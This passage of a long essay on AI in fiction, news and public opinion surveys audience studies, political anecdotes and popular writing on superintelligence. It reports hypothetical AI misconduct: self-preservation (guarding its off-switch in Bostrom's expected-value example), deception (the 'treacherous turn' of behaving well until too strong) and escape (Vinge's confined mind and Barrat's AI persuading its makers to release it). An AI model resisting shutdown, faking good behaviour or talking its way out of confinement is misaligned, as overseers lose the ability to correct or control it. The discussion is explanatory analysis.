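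Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues cite two other studies with different results. Zhai and colleagues used automated analysis on news pictures from the website AI Topics and found that robots were the most common type of image and became more common between 2015 and 2019. Kong found people in 72% of the *New York Times*'s AI pictures and 85% of *China Daily*'s. The results seem to depend on the publication, the year and the method of counting. The German sample left out tabloids because they had published few illustrated articles about AI, so it offers little evidence about the newspapers that critics most often have in mind. None of these researchers measured how the pictures affected readers.

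### Regular viewers and a whole film

When Brewer and colleagues surveyed their respondents again in the autumn of 2020, those who watched a lot of science fiction had not, on average, changed their minds about AI since March. But the researchers had asked about science fiction as a whole, without separating people who watched the kindly android Data in *Star Trek* from people who watched *The Terminator*, so opposite effects could have cancelled out.

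The researchers did find differences when they looked at what else viewers did. The table shows the support for AI their statistical model predicts for the autumn, on the same 0-to-4 scale.

| | Seldom or never watches science fiction | Watches it nearly every day |
|---|---|---|
| Seldom follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows it nearly every day | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Seldom talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
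| Talks about it nearly every day | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Watching science fiction was associated with a warmer view of AI among people who kept up with technology news, but a much colder one among people who often talked about technology with friends and family. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the mostly favourable news made the frightening films look exaggerated, and that menacing machines make better conversation than helpful ones. This is a guess, because they didn't measure what people said in these conversations. They also caution against overstating the pattern, because the combinations of science fiction with news and with conversation together explained less than one additional percent of the variation in people's views.

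Horstmann and Krämer (2019), in *Great Expectations?*, asked about particular robots instead of the whole genre. They showed 433 people a list of 25 robots from films and television and asked which ones they remembered and how they felt about them. Nine were generally disliked, including HAL 9000, Ultron and two Terminators. The more of these villains people remembered, the more strongly they agreed with statements such as "Robots will try to free themselves from humans." Someone who remembered all nine would score about 0.7 higher on a five-point scale than someone who remembered none.

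This is one of the clearer links between frightening films and frightening expectations, but it has the same weakness as Young and Carpenter's findings about fans, because the participants were not assigned films to watch. People who worry about robots may also remember the villains better. Familiarity with fictional robots, contact with real ones and exposure to reports about them together explained only 5% of the differences in these expectations. Horstmann and Krämer also measured general anxiety about humanlike robots, with statements such as "I don't know why, but humanoid robots scare me", and found no significant link between that anxiety and the number of villains a person knew.

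In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch either the full-length film *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with failing memory befriends his care robot, or a comedy from the same year about a man who claims to have built a time machine. The students filled in a questionnaire straight afterwards and another about two weeks later.

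Those who had seen the robot film said they had a much clearer idea of what a care robot is. The difference was one point on a five-point scale, and it was almost as large two weeks later. But one question was whether they could name chores that such a robot might do for elderly people, and they had just watched a robot do them for an hour and a half. The result probably reflects what they had learned from the film more than any change in their opinions.

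The two groups of students were about equally willing to use a care robot themselves or to get one for a relative. Appel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that science fiction makes people more accepting of new technology. They reason that the film gave students a clearer idea of the robot, that students with a clearer idea felt it fitted better with their values, and that those who felt this were more willing to use one. Only the film was randomly assigned, so the last two steps rest on correlations between answers on the same questionnaire. Students who already liked the idea of care robots may have given higher scores on all three measures.

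The experiment had too few participants to rule out that the film made students considerably more willing to use a robot, or somewhat less willing. *Robot and Frank* is also a gentle film, and the researchers acknowledge that a story about a dangerous machine might have had the opposite effect. Their experiment therefore cannot settle the argument about *The Terminator*.

Frightening films may also change opinions other than the ones people usually ask about. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) describes three experiments on dystopian fiction in general, not on AI. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Critics had expected them to reduce trust in politics, but the experiments found no sign of this, so a study that measured only trust would have found no effect.

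### Imagining a future and expecting one

Most of these researchers asked whether people like or fear AI, but Vicsek and Pinter asked what people can picture. People can picture a future without expecting it, just as someone can describe a burglary in detail without believing that burglars are likely to come. Films could supply much of the material people use to imagine a future and still have little influence on whether they think it will probably happen.

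Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or engineering. They interviewed 30 in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the other 30 in 2024 and 2025. They asked each student to imagine one very bad and one very good future involving AI and robots, regardless of how likely either was. They asked separately what the student expected to happen.

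In interviews, students easily described bad futures with AI, such as wars between people and machines, robot dictatorships and a world in which nobody needs human beings any more. About a third of them just named a film, such as *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, and assumed that the interviewer would know what they meant. The students' descriptions of good futures were short and vague. They hoped for better healthcare or more security, and many described a slightly more convenient version of the present, with robots that cook and wash up. Across all the interviews, the researchers found only a few references to films as a source of hope, including one to *Her*. They use the term "imagination gap" for this difference between how easily people describe bad AI futures in detail and how hard they find it to describe good ones.

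Films had reached even students who avoided them. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those had mentioned it earlier in the interview. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." If jokes, memes and conversations spread the plot to people who never watch the film, comparing viewers with non-viewers, as most surveys do, will underestimate any effect the film has.

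Only two students thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was completely unrealistic. Most believed that films exaggerate real problems for the sake of the story. The worst scenarios were the ones they could describe best, but they generally put these 100 to 200 years away. They thought a modestly helpful future, with robots around the house, was more achievable. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films so one-sided. Vicsek and Pinter warn that people may dismiss a real problem simply because it sounds like a film.

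In the second round of interviews, students who had used ChatGPT or an image generator relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some thought the new tools made science fiction more believable, while others thought they showed how exaggerated it was. Students in the first round had often said that machines would not match human creativity for the foreseeable future, but hardly anyone said so in the second.

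These interviews are good evidence of how the students talked, but weaker evidence of why. Vicsek and Pinter define the gap as a result of the dystopian stories in circulation, but they had no comparison group that had grown up without such stories. Bad futures may be easier to describe for other reasons. Disaster makes a better story, as one student pointed out. People might find it just as hard to describe a wonderful future for medicine or farming, but nobody asked them to. The two rounds also involved different students, which may explain part of the change between them. The 60 participants were all young people at universities in one city, so the interviews cannot show how common the gap is elsewhere.

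Vicsek and Pinter also think their results support the distraction hypothesis. Their students' dystopias were mostly about conscious machines and uprisings, with much less attention to present problems such as biased algorithms, especially in the earlier round. But the interviewers had asked about the next 50 to 100 years and invited students to imagine the worst. Those questions naturally bring *The Matrix* to mind, and a student who mentioned it might still have cared more about biased algorithms if asked about the present. To demonstrate distraction, researchers would need evidence that thinking about one danger reduces people's concern about the other.

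As a remedy, Vicsek and Pinter propose giving people better material. They recommend an exercise called backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it would like and then works backwards to the steps that could lead there. It is unknown whether this would narrow the gap for people who don't take part, and Vicsek and Pinter say that such visions would have to reach a wider public.

### Presidents and campaigners

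A film that leaves public opinion unchanged could still affect policy if someone in power watches it. The best-known case is *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager looking for computer games breaks into a military computer and starts a simulated nuclear war that the machine then tries to fight for real. Ronald Reagan saw it at Camp David in June 1983. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

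For an anecdote, this is unusually good evidence of influence, because the film led Reagan to ask a question, an official looked into it, and a directive followed. It is still a single case, and specialists had been warning about the security of military computers since the 1960s, so a directive might have come without the film. *WarGames* seems to have moved the subject up the president's agenda. But Reagan was worried that an outsider could break into the system, and the directive dealt with that rather than the danger of a machine that acts on its own.

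The evidence about Joe Biden is thinner. When Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is an AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film would have given him plenty more to worry about. This is one aide's remark, and Biden may already have been worried. Reed also said that the president had seen fake pictures of himself and heard cloned voices. The film is unlikely to have been the reason for the order, because the White House announced on 21 July that it was preparing one, only nine days after the film opened in American cinemas.

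Carpenter studied policy makers and campaigners more systematically. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading figures in the movement to ban autonomous weapons and observed its main events. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, a blog post about the same debate, she wrote that most of the comparisons with science fiction came from journalists and independent bloggers, and fewer from the campaign organisations. She thought that jokes about films often eased tension between people arguing over the weapons and reminded them that they had something in common. Interviews and observation can show how people involved in making policy use films when they talk to one another, but not whether those people would have wanted a different treaty if *The Terminator* had never been made.

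## Superintelligence reaches general readers, 1993–2016

Between 1993 and 2016, a few writers presented the uncontrollable machine, familiar from novels and films, as a forecast in lectures, magazine essays and bestsellers. Critics could then ask them for dates, evidence and reasons, which nobody had expected from fiction such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

### Vinge's thirty years

In March 1993, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Vinge (1993) predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that, shortly afterwards, "the human era will be ended". He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for decades, so he gave specific dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005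 or after 2030, which is still about four years away.

Vinge called the event "the Singularity", a point beyond which existing ways of predicting the future stop working. He took the mechanism from Good's intelligence explosion but thought Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that a superintelligent machine would not be anybody's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought the Singularity could start with a single computer, but also with a large network that might "wake up", or with people who became superhuman through biology or closer links with their machines.

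Vinge expected the obvious safeguards to fail. He thought a ban would only ensure that somebody else built the machine first, because advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages. Nor did he think confinement would work for long. He asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house by guards who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would live through a year in about half a minute of the guards' time, and could eventually think of "helpful advice" that would lead to an escape. Asimov's robots go wrong because they have to interpret their built-in rules, but Vinge expected competition to discourage the use of such rules at all. He thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competitors would prefer machines without them.

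The abstract of Vinge's paper is sensational in the sense used here, because it states as fact that the human era will end. Later in the paper he is much more measured, and reports that some specialists thought the computers of 1992 might be ten billion times less powerful than a brain. If they were right, he writes, hardware would stop improving before anything woke up. The abstract doesn't mention this possibility.

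### Joy's change of mind

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reached a wider audience in April 2000 with *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay in the magazine *Wired*. Joy (2000) dates his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that people would soon become robots or merge with them. Joy had read Asimov and watched *Star Trek* as a boy, and he wondered why the Borg, the half-machine conquerors in *Star Trek*, had not worried him earlier. By his own account, decades of science fiction had left him thinking of sentient robots as fantasy, and Kurzweil, an engineer he respected, changed his mind in one evening. This is one man's memory, but it does not fit the idea that people get their fear of AI from films.

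Joy quotes a passage from one of Kurzweil's books about how people might lose control to machines without any revolt. People hand over more and more decisions because the machines decide better. Eventually society becomes so complicated that only the machines can run it, and switching them off "would amount to suicide". Butler had made much the same argument in 1863. Joy reveals only after the quotation that it was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy had already tried the passage on his friends in the same way, watching their faces as they found out who wrote it. This resembles a survey experiment on the effect of an author's name, although Joy had no comparison group who knew the name from the start.

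Joy's own argument is mainly that robots, engineered microbes and molecule-sized machines might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He thought a small group could build such things, because the work would take knowledge more than rare materials or large factories. He expected computers to be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning giving up certain kinds of research altogether, as the United States had given up biological weapons.

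Joy's essay spread quickly. Karin (2000) reported that it was "getting a lot of buzz" and that CNN had interviewed Joy about it. The Canadian newspaper the *Globe and Mail* asked the science fiction novelist Sawyer to respond, as he recalled in *Bill Joy, 15 years on* (2015). A New Jersey paper ran Dixon's *Manifest Technology* (2000) under the question "Star Trek or Terminator?" Editors presented Joy's warning through fiction even though he was a leading engineer writing about real research.

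Critics mostly accepted that the dangers were worth discussing. Brown and Duguid (2000) compared Joy's vision to a juggernaut and replied that his seeing no controls for it didn't mean there were none. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they blamed the "tunnel vision" of technological prophecy, which ignores how society tempers new inventions. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, thought that the technologies were coming anyway and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight instead of relinquishment. Davies objected to the predicted date in a letter that *Wired* printed in July 2000, reproduced in *Letters to the Editor*. Much AI research did not even use the full power of existing computers, Davies argued, so the bottleneck was understanding intelligence.

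### Kurzweil's curves

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) was much more optimistic than Joy. He used Vinge's word "singularity" for a period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected people to merge with their machines and live as long as they wanted. Cave and Dihal's term for this hope is immortality, and their term for Joy's fear is inhumanity.

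Kurzweil mainly argues that people expect steady growth when they should expect repeated doubling. He tells the story of a man who feels safe going on holiday because lily pads cover less than 1% of his lake. The pads double every few days, and seven doublings multiply them by 128, so a few weeks later he returns to find the lake covered and his fish dead. One of Kurzweil's real examples is the scientists who doubted in 1990 that anyone could read the whole human genome in fifteen years, because reading a ten-thousandth of it had taken a year.

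He then applies this to progress in general, which he measures in years at the pace of 2000, and claims that the pace doubles every decade. Counting each decade at the pace it reaches by its end, the ten years to 2010 are worth 20 years of progress, the next ten 40, and the last decade of the century 10,240. The total is 20,460, which agrees with his figure of about 20,000 for the century. Half of it comes from the final decade, so the forecast depends on the doubling continuing to the end. If the pace stopped rising in 2060, the century would bring about 3,800 years of progress, less than a fifth of the total.

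Kurzweil put the Singularity at around 2045 and expected a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* traces the 2045 date largely to a projection of computer hardware and a guess about how much machine computation would disrupt society. Davies's objection applies here too, although Kurzweil tried to answer it by arguing that scientists would copy the brain's methods. A reviewer on the discussion site LessWrong, in *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, suspected him of picking only the technologies that fitted his curves.

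The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* reported in October 2005 that the book was at the top of Amazon's list of science bestsellers. The *New York Times* reviewer Janet Maslin called it "startling in scope and bravado", and Penguin Random House still uses the line to advertise it. The ranking and the review don't show how many readers came to expect a Singularity.

James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, took a gloomier view in *Our Final Invention* (2013). The book opens with an AI that works out how to persuade its makers to let it out after they have cut it off from the internet. Barrat interviewed Vinge, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and others, and found an unpublished note from 1998 in which Good reconsidered his claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". Although billionaires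 recommended Bostrom's book, Barrat had brought most of its arguments to general readers a year before it appeared.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is a difficult academic book. In the preface he warns that many of its points are probably wrong.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* begins with a fable. Some sparrows, tired of building nests, decide to look for an owl's egg so that they can have an owl to help them, mind their young and watch out for the cat. A one-eyed sparrow called Scronkfinkle asks whether they should learn to tame owls first. The others answer that finding an egg will be hard enough, and fly off. The few who stay behind find it very difficult to work out how to tame an owl without one to practise on. Bostrom says that nobody knows how the story ends, and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

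The owl needs no grudge against sparrows to be dangerous. But the fable takes for granted that owls eat sparrows, and Bostrom has to explain why a superintelligence would be more like an owl than like a very good calculator. His case runs roughly as follows:

1. People may one day build a machine with about human ability, by programming it, copying a brain or some other route.
2. That machine, or its makers, might improve it so quickly that it gets far ahead of every rival before anyone can react.
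3. Its intelligence would not guarantee that it had good goals.
4. Almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off.
5. Nobody knows how to write down a goal that remains safe when something much cleverer than its author pursues it.

The third step is what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, a programmer who reverses the scoring in a chess program gets one that searches for ways to lose, which takes as much skill as searching for ways to win. Some philosophers believe that a sufficiently rational being would discover what is right and do it. Bostrom replies that he means intelligence in a narrow sense, as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and that a machine could have plenty of it without caring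 about morality. The thesis is only about what is possible. It cannot show that a bad goal is likely, because engineers do not choose goals at random.

The fourth step is the instrumental convergence thesis, which implies that more goals are dangerous than one might expect. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same intermediate goals: to keep existing, keep their present final goals, become more intelligent, improve their technology and acquire resources.

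Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine will make a million paperclips if it runs and none if its owners switch it off first, and that there is a 10% chance they will. Its expected output is 900,000 paperclips. Reducing that chance to 1% would raise expected output to 990,000, so a machine that always picks the action with the highest expected output will do so, even with no fear of death. The same reasoning applies to a machine that cures patients. But if guarding the switch used up a tenth of the paperclip machine's output, its expected output would be only 891,000, and it should leave the switch alone. The argument therefore works best for a machine so capable that it can resist with little loss of output, and whose makers have not managed to make obedience part of its goal.

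The paperclip example is Bostrom's own, and he had used it since 2003. In it, an AI that runs a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it turns first the Earth and then much of the universe into them. The novelist Calum Chace, retelling the story for the book recommendation site Five Books, notes that people are made of atoms and would be turned into paperclips too. He calls the idea absurd but useful, because it shows that such a machine "doesn't have to hate humans".

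Bostrom also considers the obvious fix of asking for exactly a million paperclips. A machine whose only goal is to meet this target can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it might use up the Earth building better and better instruments to check. Testing the machine first might not help, because a clever machine with a bad goal would have reason to behave well until it was too strong to stop. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn".

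The argument also does not depend on consciousness. The machine only has to predict the results of its actions and choose among them, and the danger to people is the same whether or not it experiences anything. Bostrom does think that consciousness would affect the value of the future that followed. He imagines a future full of technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them, and compares it to a Disneyland without children.

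### From the book to the headlines

Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Two months later he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". The physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists had published a warning in May, in a newspaper article prompted by the science fiction film *Transcendence*, and Hawking gave another to the BBC in December. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote in January 2015 that he didn't understand why some people were not concerned.

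Editors then shortened what these people had said. The table compares four headlines with the statements behind them.

| Original statement | Headline | Missing from the headline |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, in an extract for *Slate*, on how intelligence relates to goals | "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines" | The argument about goals |
| Musk: if he had to guess, the biggest existential threat was probably AI | "Elon Musk: Artificial intelligence is our biggest existential threat" (*Guardian*) | "If" and "probably" |
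| Hawking: existing AI is very useful, but full AI could end the human race | "Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind" (BBC) | The difference between existing and full AI |
| An open letter by AI researchers and others, asking for more research to make AI reliable and beneficial | "Experts pledge to rein in AI research" (BBC) | The request for more research |

The last headline nearly reverses the letter's meaning. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called the headline a falsehood and complained that journalists kept quoting Musk and Hawking, who were not AI researchers. But some of the drama came from Musk and Bostrom themselves. The image of the demon was Musk's, and Bostrom compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb.

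None of the four headlines explains why a machine would harm anyone, and readers could easily supply a reason from films. *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, introduced Bostrom's book as "detailed arguments in support of your fears of Skynet". The comparison is partly right, because in *Terminator 2* (1991) Skynet attacks when its operators try to switch it off, a motive Bostrom would recognise. But Skynet has become self-aware by then, and it goes on to fight a long war that people have some chance of winning. Bostrom's machine could be dangerous without self-awareness, and he expects no war because people would be too weak to fight one.

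Slate Star Codex's *If The Media Reported On Other Dangers Like It Does AI Risk* (2014), by a blogger who took the danger seriously, made fun of these habits. One of its imaginary reports begins with a thriller plot that might soon become "political fact". In another, a nuclear war could destroy civilisation and also put thousands of people out of work. The blogger admitted that the real coverage had been much better than he expected. One commenter had assumed that "an AI" meant something conscious and nearly all-knowing, and another explained that it meant a program that solves problems and might solve the wrong one.

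Tim Urban kept more of the argument in a long illustrated essay on his blog *Wait But Why* in January 2015. He told readers to stop thinking of robots and films, then used Kurzweil's curves to argue that superintelligence might be close and Bostrom's reasoning to explain why it might be deadly. His version of the paperclip machine is Turry, an AI built by a small company to write friendly advertising notes in convincing handwriting. Turry gets internet access for an hour, and a month later it has killed everyone on Earth because people might have interfered with the notes. The story is as vivid as any headline in the table, but it keeps reasoning that a drier summary can lose, since a reader who finishes it knows that Turry hated nobody.

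Musk also recommended Urban's essay. He gave $10 million to AI safety research in January 2015, and that December he helped found OpenAI, whose stated aim was to develop AI to benefit humanity. Bostrom's book therefore had a fairly clear influence on a few rich, technically minded people, though Musk may have been worried before he read it. Its influence on everyone else is much harder to judge, and many more people had encountered the subject in films. In a 2016 CBS News survey cited by Kelley and colleagues, only 19% of respondents had seen none of the AI films on a list that included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

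### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) measured how the *New York Times* covered AI from 1986 to 2016. From more than 3 million articles, Fast and Horvitz picked out over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three online workers to read each paragraph, rate its relevance to AI and its optimism on five-point scales, and tick from a list any hopes or concerns it contained. They then dropped paragraphs with low relevance scores, grouped the rest by article, and counted an article as optimistic if its average optimism rating was above the midpoint.

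Coverage fell after 1987, when funding and enthusiasm for AI declined sharply, and reached its lowest point in 1995, then began to climb steeply in late 2009. By 2016, AI's share of the paper's articles was more than four times what it had been in 2009, according to the summary for general readers in HackerNoon's *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. Fast and Horvitz do not know what caused the rise, but they note that it followed advances in deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, and a front-page story about a meeting of worried computer scientists. Bostrom's book and Musk's warnings cannot have started the rise, because they came almost five years after it began.

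Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by about two or three to one over the thirty years. Kelley and colleagues cite another study that also did not find that AI news was mostly negative. But the share of AI articles that included fear of losing control of AI was more than three times as large in recent years as in the 1980s. Worry about jobs and hope for AI in medicine also rose sharply. Critics of alarmist coverage and critics of hype could therefore both find plenty of examples in the same newspaper.

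The figures for loss of control are somewhat uncertain. The workers found only 231 mentions in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year, and a mention counted even if only one worker marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about one in five of the marked paragraphs did not express it. They also gave Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as examples of loss of control, so a film review could have counted as a concern about AI. The newspaper's coverage of AI in fiction grew over the same period, which may explain part of the increase.

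Fast and Horvitz write about public perception, but they measured what one newspaper printed. As a check, they trained a program on the workers' ratings and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, where mentions of losing control rose in the same way. The trend was therefore less likely to be peculiar to the *New York Times*, though Reddit users often discuss the news and may have been repeating it. Fast and Horvitz also cite a 2015 poll for the British Science Association in which one person in three thought AI was a threat to humanity. Nobody had asked the same question in earlier years, so the poll cannot show whether the warnings had changed anyone's mind.

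### Overpopulation on Mars and other objections

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the most quoted reply to the warnings. He said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought the problem might be real one day but was too far off for anyone to do anything useful about it. He also thought that talk of killer robots distracted people from the jobs that AI would soon take. Fast and Horvitz's figures do not fit this early form of the distraction hypothesis well, because worries about jobs and about losing control of AI grew together in the *New York Times*. The newspaper might still have written more about jobs if it had ignored the worry about losing control, and a count of articles cannot rule that out.

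Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, later answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. A Slate Star Codex post argued that anyone who accepts that humanity must eventually solve the problem can hardly call investigating it a waste of money, when Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from one boxing match as the world had ever spent on AI risk. Ng's doubt about early research is harder to dismiss, and Bostrom partly concedes it in the fable, where the sparrows make little progress without an owl. The disagreement is largely about whether researchers would have enough time to learn once a superintelligence existed.

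In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that stories of AI taking over project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argued that being clever is not the same as wanting something, and that there is no reason why a clever machine should want to rule.

Pinker's premise that intelligence is separate from goals is almost the same as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Pinker concludes from it that ambition won't appear by itself, while Bostrom concludes that kindness won't either. Pinker's charge applies to Čapek's robots, who want to be masters, but not to the paperclip machine, which resists being switched off because staying on leads to more paperclips. To answer Bostrom, Pinker would have to show that engineers are unlikely to build something that pursues a single aim so relentlessly, which is more a question of engineering than of psychology.

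Other critics appealed to the experts. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* describes how the usual response shifted, after Gates, Hawking and Musk spoke up, from saying that only cranks believed in the danger to saying that no real specialists did. To find out what specialists thought, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, wrote to 193 fellows of the main American association of AI researchers. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it, and eighty of them replied.

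| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of the 80 |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

*MIT Technology Review* published the results in September 2016 under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had not asked whether superintelligence was a threat. They wrote that Bostrom's argument does not require superintelligence to be close, and that three-quarters of the experts Etzioni surveyed expected it to arrive some day. They cited an earlier survey, which Bostrom had helped to run, in which more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

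Neither survey reliably shows what the whole field believed. More than half of the fellows did not answer Etzioni, and he had criticised the earlier survey for drawing many respondents from conferences that attract people already interested in the subject. His poll is decent evidence that senior researchers in 2016 did not expect superintelligence soon, but it does not show whether they feared it. A fellow who was terrified of superintelligence but expected it in forty years would have chosen "more than 25 years", and that answer would have helped to justify the headline.

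## TED talks and calmer books, 2015–2021

*What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Bostrom, 2015) condenses a book-length argument about the danger of superintelligence into a talk of sixteen and a half minutes. Bostrom gave it at TED, a conference that films short lectures and puts them online for free. Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and bestselling writer on religion, spoke about the same danger at another TED event in June 2016. Over the next few years, several writers published books explaining AI to general readers, and most of them tried to dispel the image of the evil robot.

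### A book in a quarter of an hour

Harris's talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, lasted about fourteen minutes. Both men gave reasons as well as images, but each skipped steps a sceptic would want to see.

| | Bostrom | Harris |
|---|---|---|
| Main premises | Fairly small changes to an ape's brain made civilisation possible; machines can far exceed the physical limits of brains; a very intelligent machine need not have worthwhile goals | Intelligence is information processing in physical systems; people will keep improving their machines; humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence |
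| Steps skipped | Why a machine would pass quickly from human ability to superintelligence; why rivals could not keep up | Why continued progress must lead to superintelligence; why its goals would conflict with ours |
| Images | A train that rushes through "Humanville Station", electrodes in people's faces, King Midas, a genie | Ants on a building site, two doors, a chicken, aliens due in fifty years, a god |
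| Request | Work out how to control such a machine before anyone builds it | Think about the problem; start "something like a Manhattan Project" on safety |

Bostrom's argument about speed relies on a picture. He says most people imagine intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and the physicist Ed Witten at the other. He redraws it to include a mouse and a chimpanzee, which puts the idiot and Witten almost side by side. In his account, AI takes many years of hard work to reach the level of the mouse, then the chimpanzee, then the idiot, but passes Witten "a few moments later". The picture makes fast progress easy to imagine but gives no reason to expect it. Bostrom also points out that a nerve cell fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times. That supports the claim that machines could become far more capable than us, but not that they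 will do so quickly. He discusses how hard each further improvement might be in a chapter of his book.

According to the transcript on the subtitling site Amara, Bostrom complained that every newspaper article about the future of AI used the same picture, and he asked his audience to stop thinking in "vivid Hollywood scenarios". Half a minute later he described a superintelligence that, given the goal of making people smile, takes over the world and wires electrodes to their facial muscles. He called this a cartoon example and said that things would presumably not go wrong in that particular way, but a listener could easily remember the example without that qualification.

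Bostrom's dates were also simplified in retelling. He reported a survey in which experts gave 2040 or 2050 as the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of existing, and added that nobody really knows. Haas (2015), in a post on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a group that shares Bostrom's worries, wrote that Bostrom "posits we will hit" superintelligence by 2040 or 2050. This left out the 50% chance and replaced human-level AI with superintelligence. The simplification evidently did not come only from journalists looking for a frightening headline.

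Harris sets out his argument more explicitly. He tells doubters that they must find a mistake in one of his three assumptions, but someone could accept all three and still reject his conclusion. He says the rate of progress doesn't matter because any progress will eventually produce superintelligence. As with Good's argument, though, ever smaller improvements might never add up to much. His assumptions also don't establish what a superintelligence would want, so he turns to an analogy with ants. People don't hate ants, he says, but they wipe them out "without a qualm" to put up a building. Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, picked out this passage for the Future of Life Institute because it replaces the armies of malicious robots in films. The analogy explains how a machine could kill people without malice, but it doesn't show that engineers would build one that cares as little about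 people as builders care about ants.

Harris also repeats Vinge's figure of a mind that runs a million times faster than ours, and says it would do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. The arithmetic is about right, since a million weeks is roughly 19,200 years. But the claim assumes that thinking speeds up as much as the circuits do, and laboratory experiments would still take as long as they do now.

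Harris complained that robot films make catastrophe entertaining, whereas critics of these films usually complain that they make people afraid. He told his audience that famine isn't fun but "death by science fiction" is, and admitted that he could not summon the right emotion himself. In Cave and colleagues' later survey of the British public, far more respondents were concerned than excited about computers becoming more powerful than people, which gives Harris little support. People who attend TED events may feel differently.

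Neither speaker gave ordinary viewers much to do. To prevent an arms race and make AI safe, Harris wanted an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Three months after his talk, Google, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI to support good practice, and a York University page asked whether this was what Harris had hoped for. The timing is not evidence that his talk influenced the founding.

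The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, reported that many prominent AI researchers found his basic views implausible, or a distraction from the technology's near-term benefits and moral dilemmas. At the time, AI systems could barely guide a robot to open a door. Etzioni called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex", a phrase he took from Asimov.

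### Five million views

A website's copy of TED's data, last updated on 12 January 2020, lists 4,632,705 views for Bostrom's talk and 5,024,015 for Harris's. TED's own page for Harris showed 6,197,515 in May 2024. Harris's talk therefore gained fewer than 1.2 million views in more than four years, even though ChatGPT was released during that time. YouTube lists millions more views for each talk, but TED's totals may already include some of them, so adding the figures together could count some views twice.

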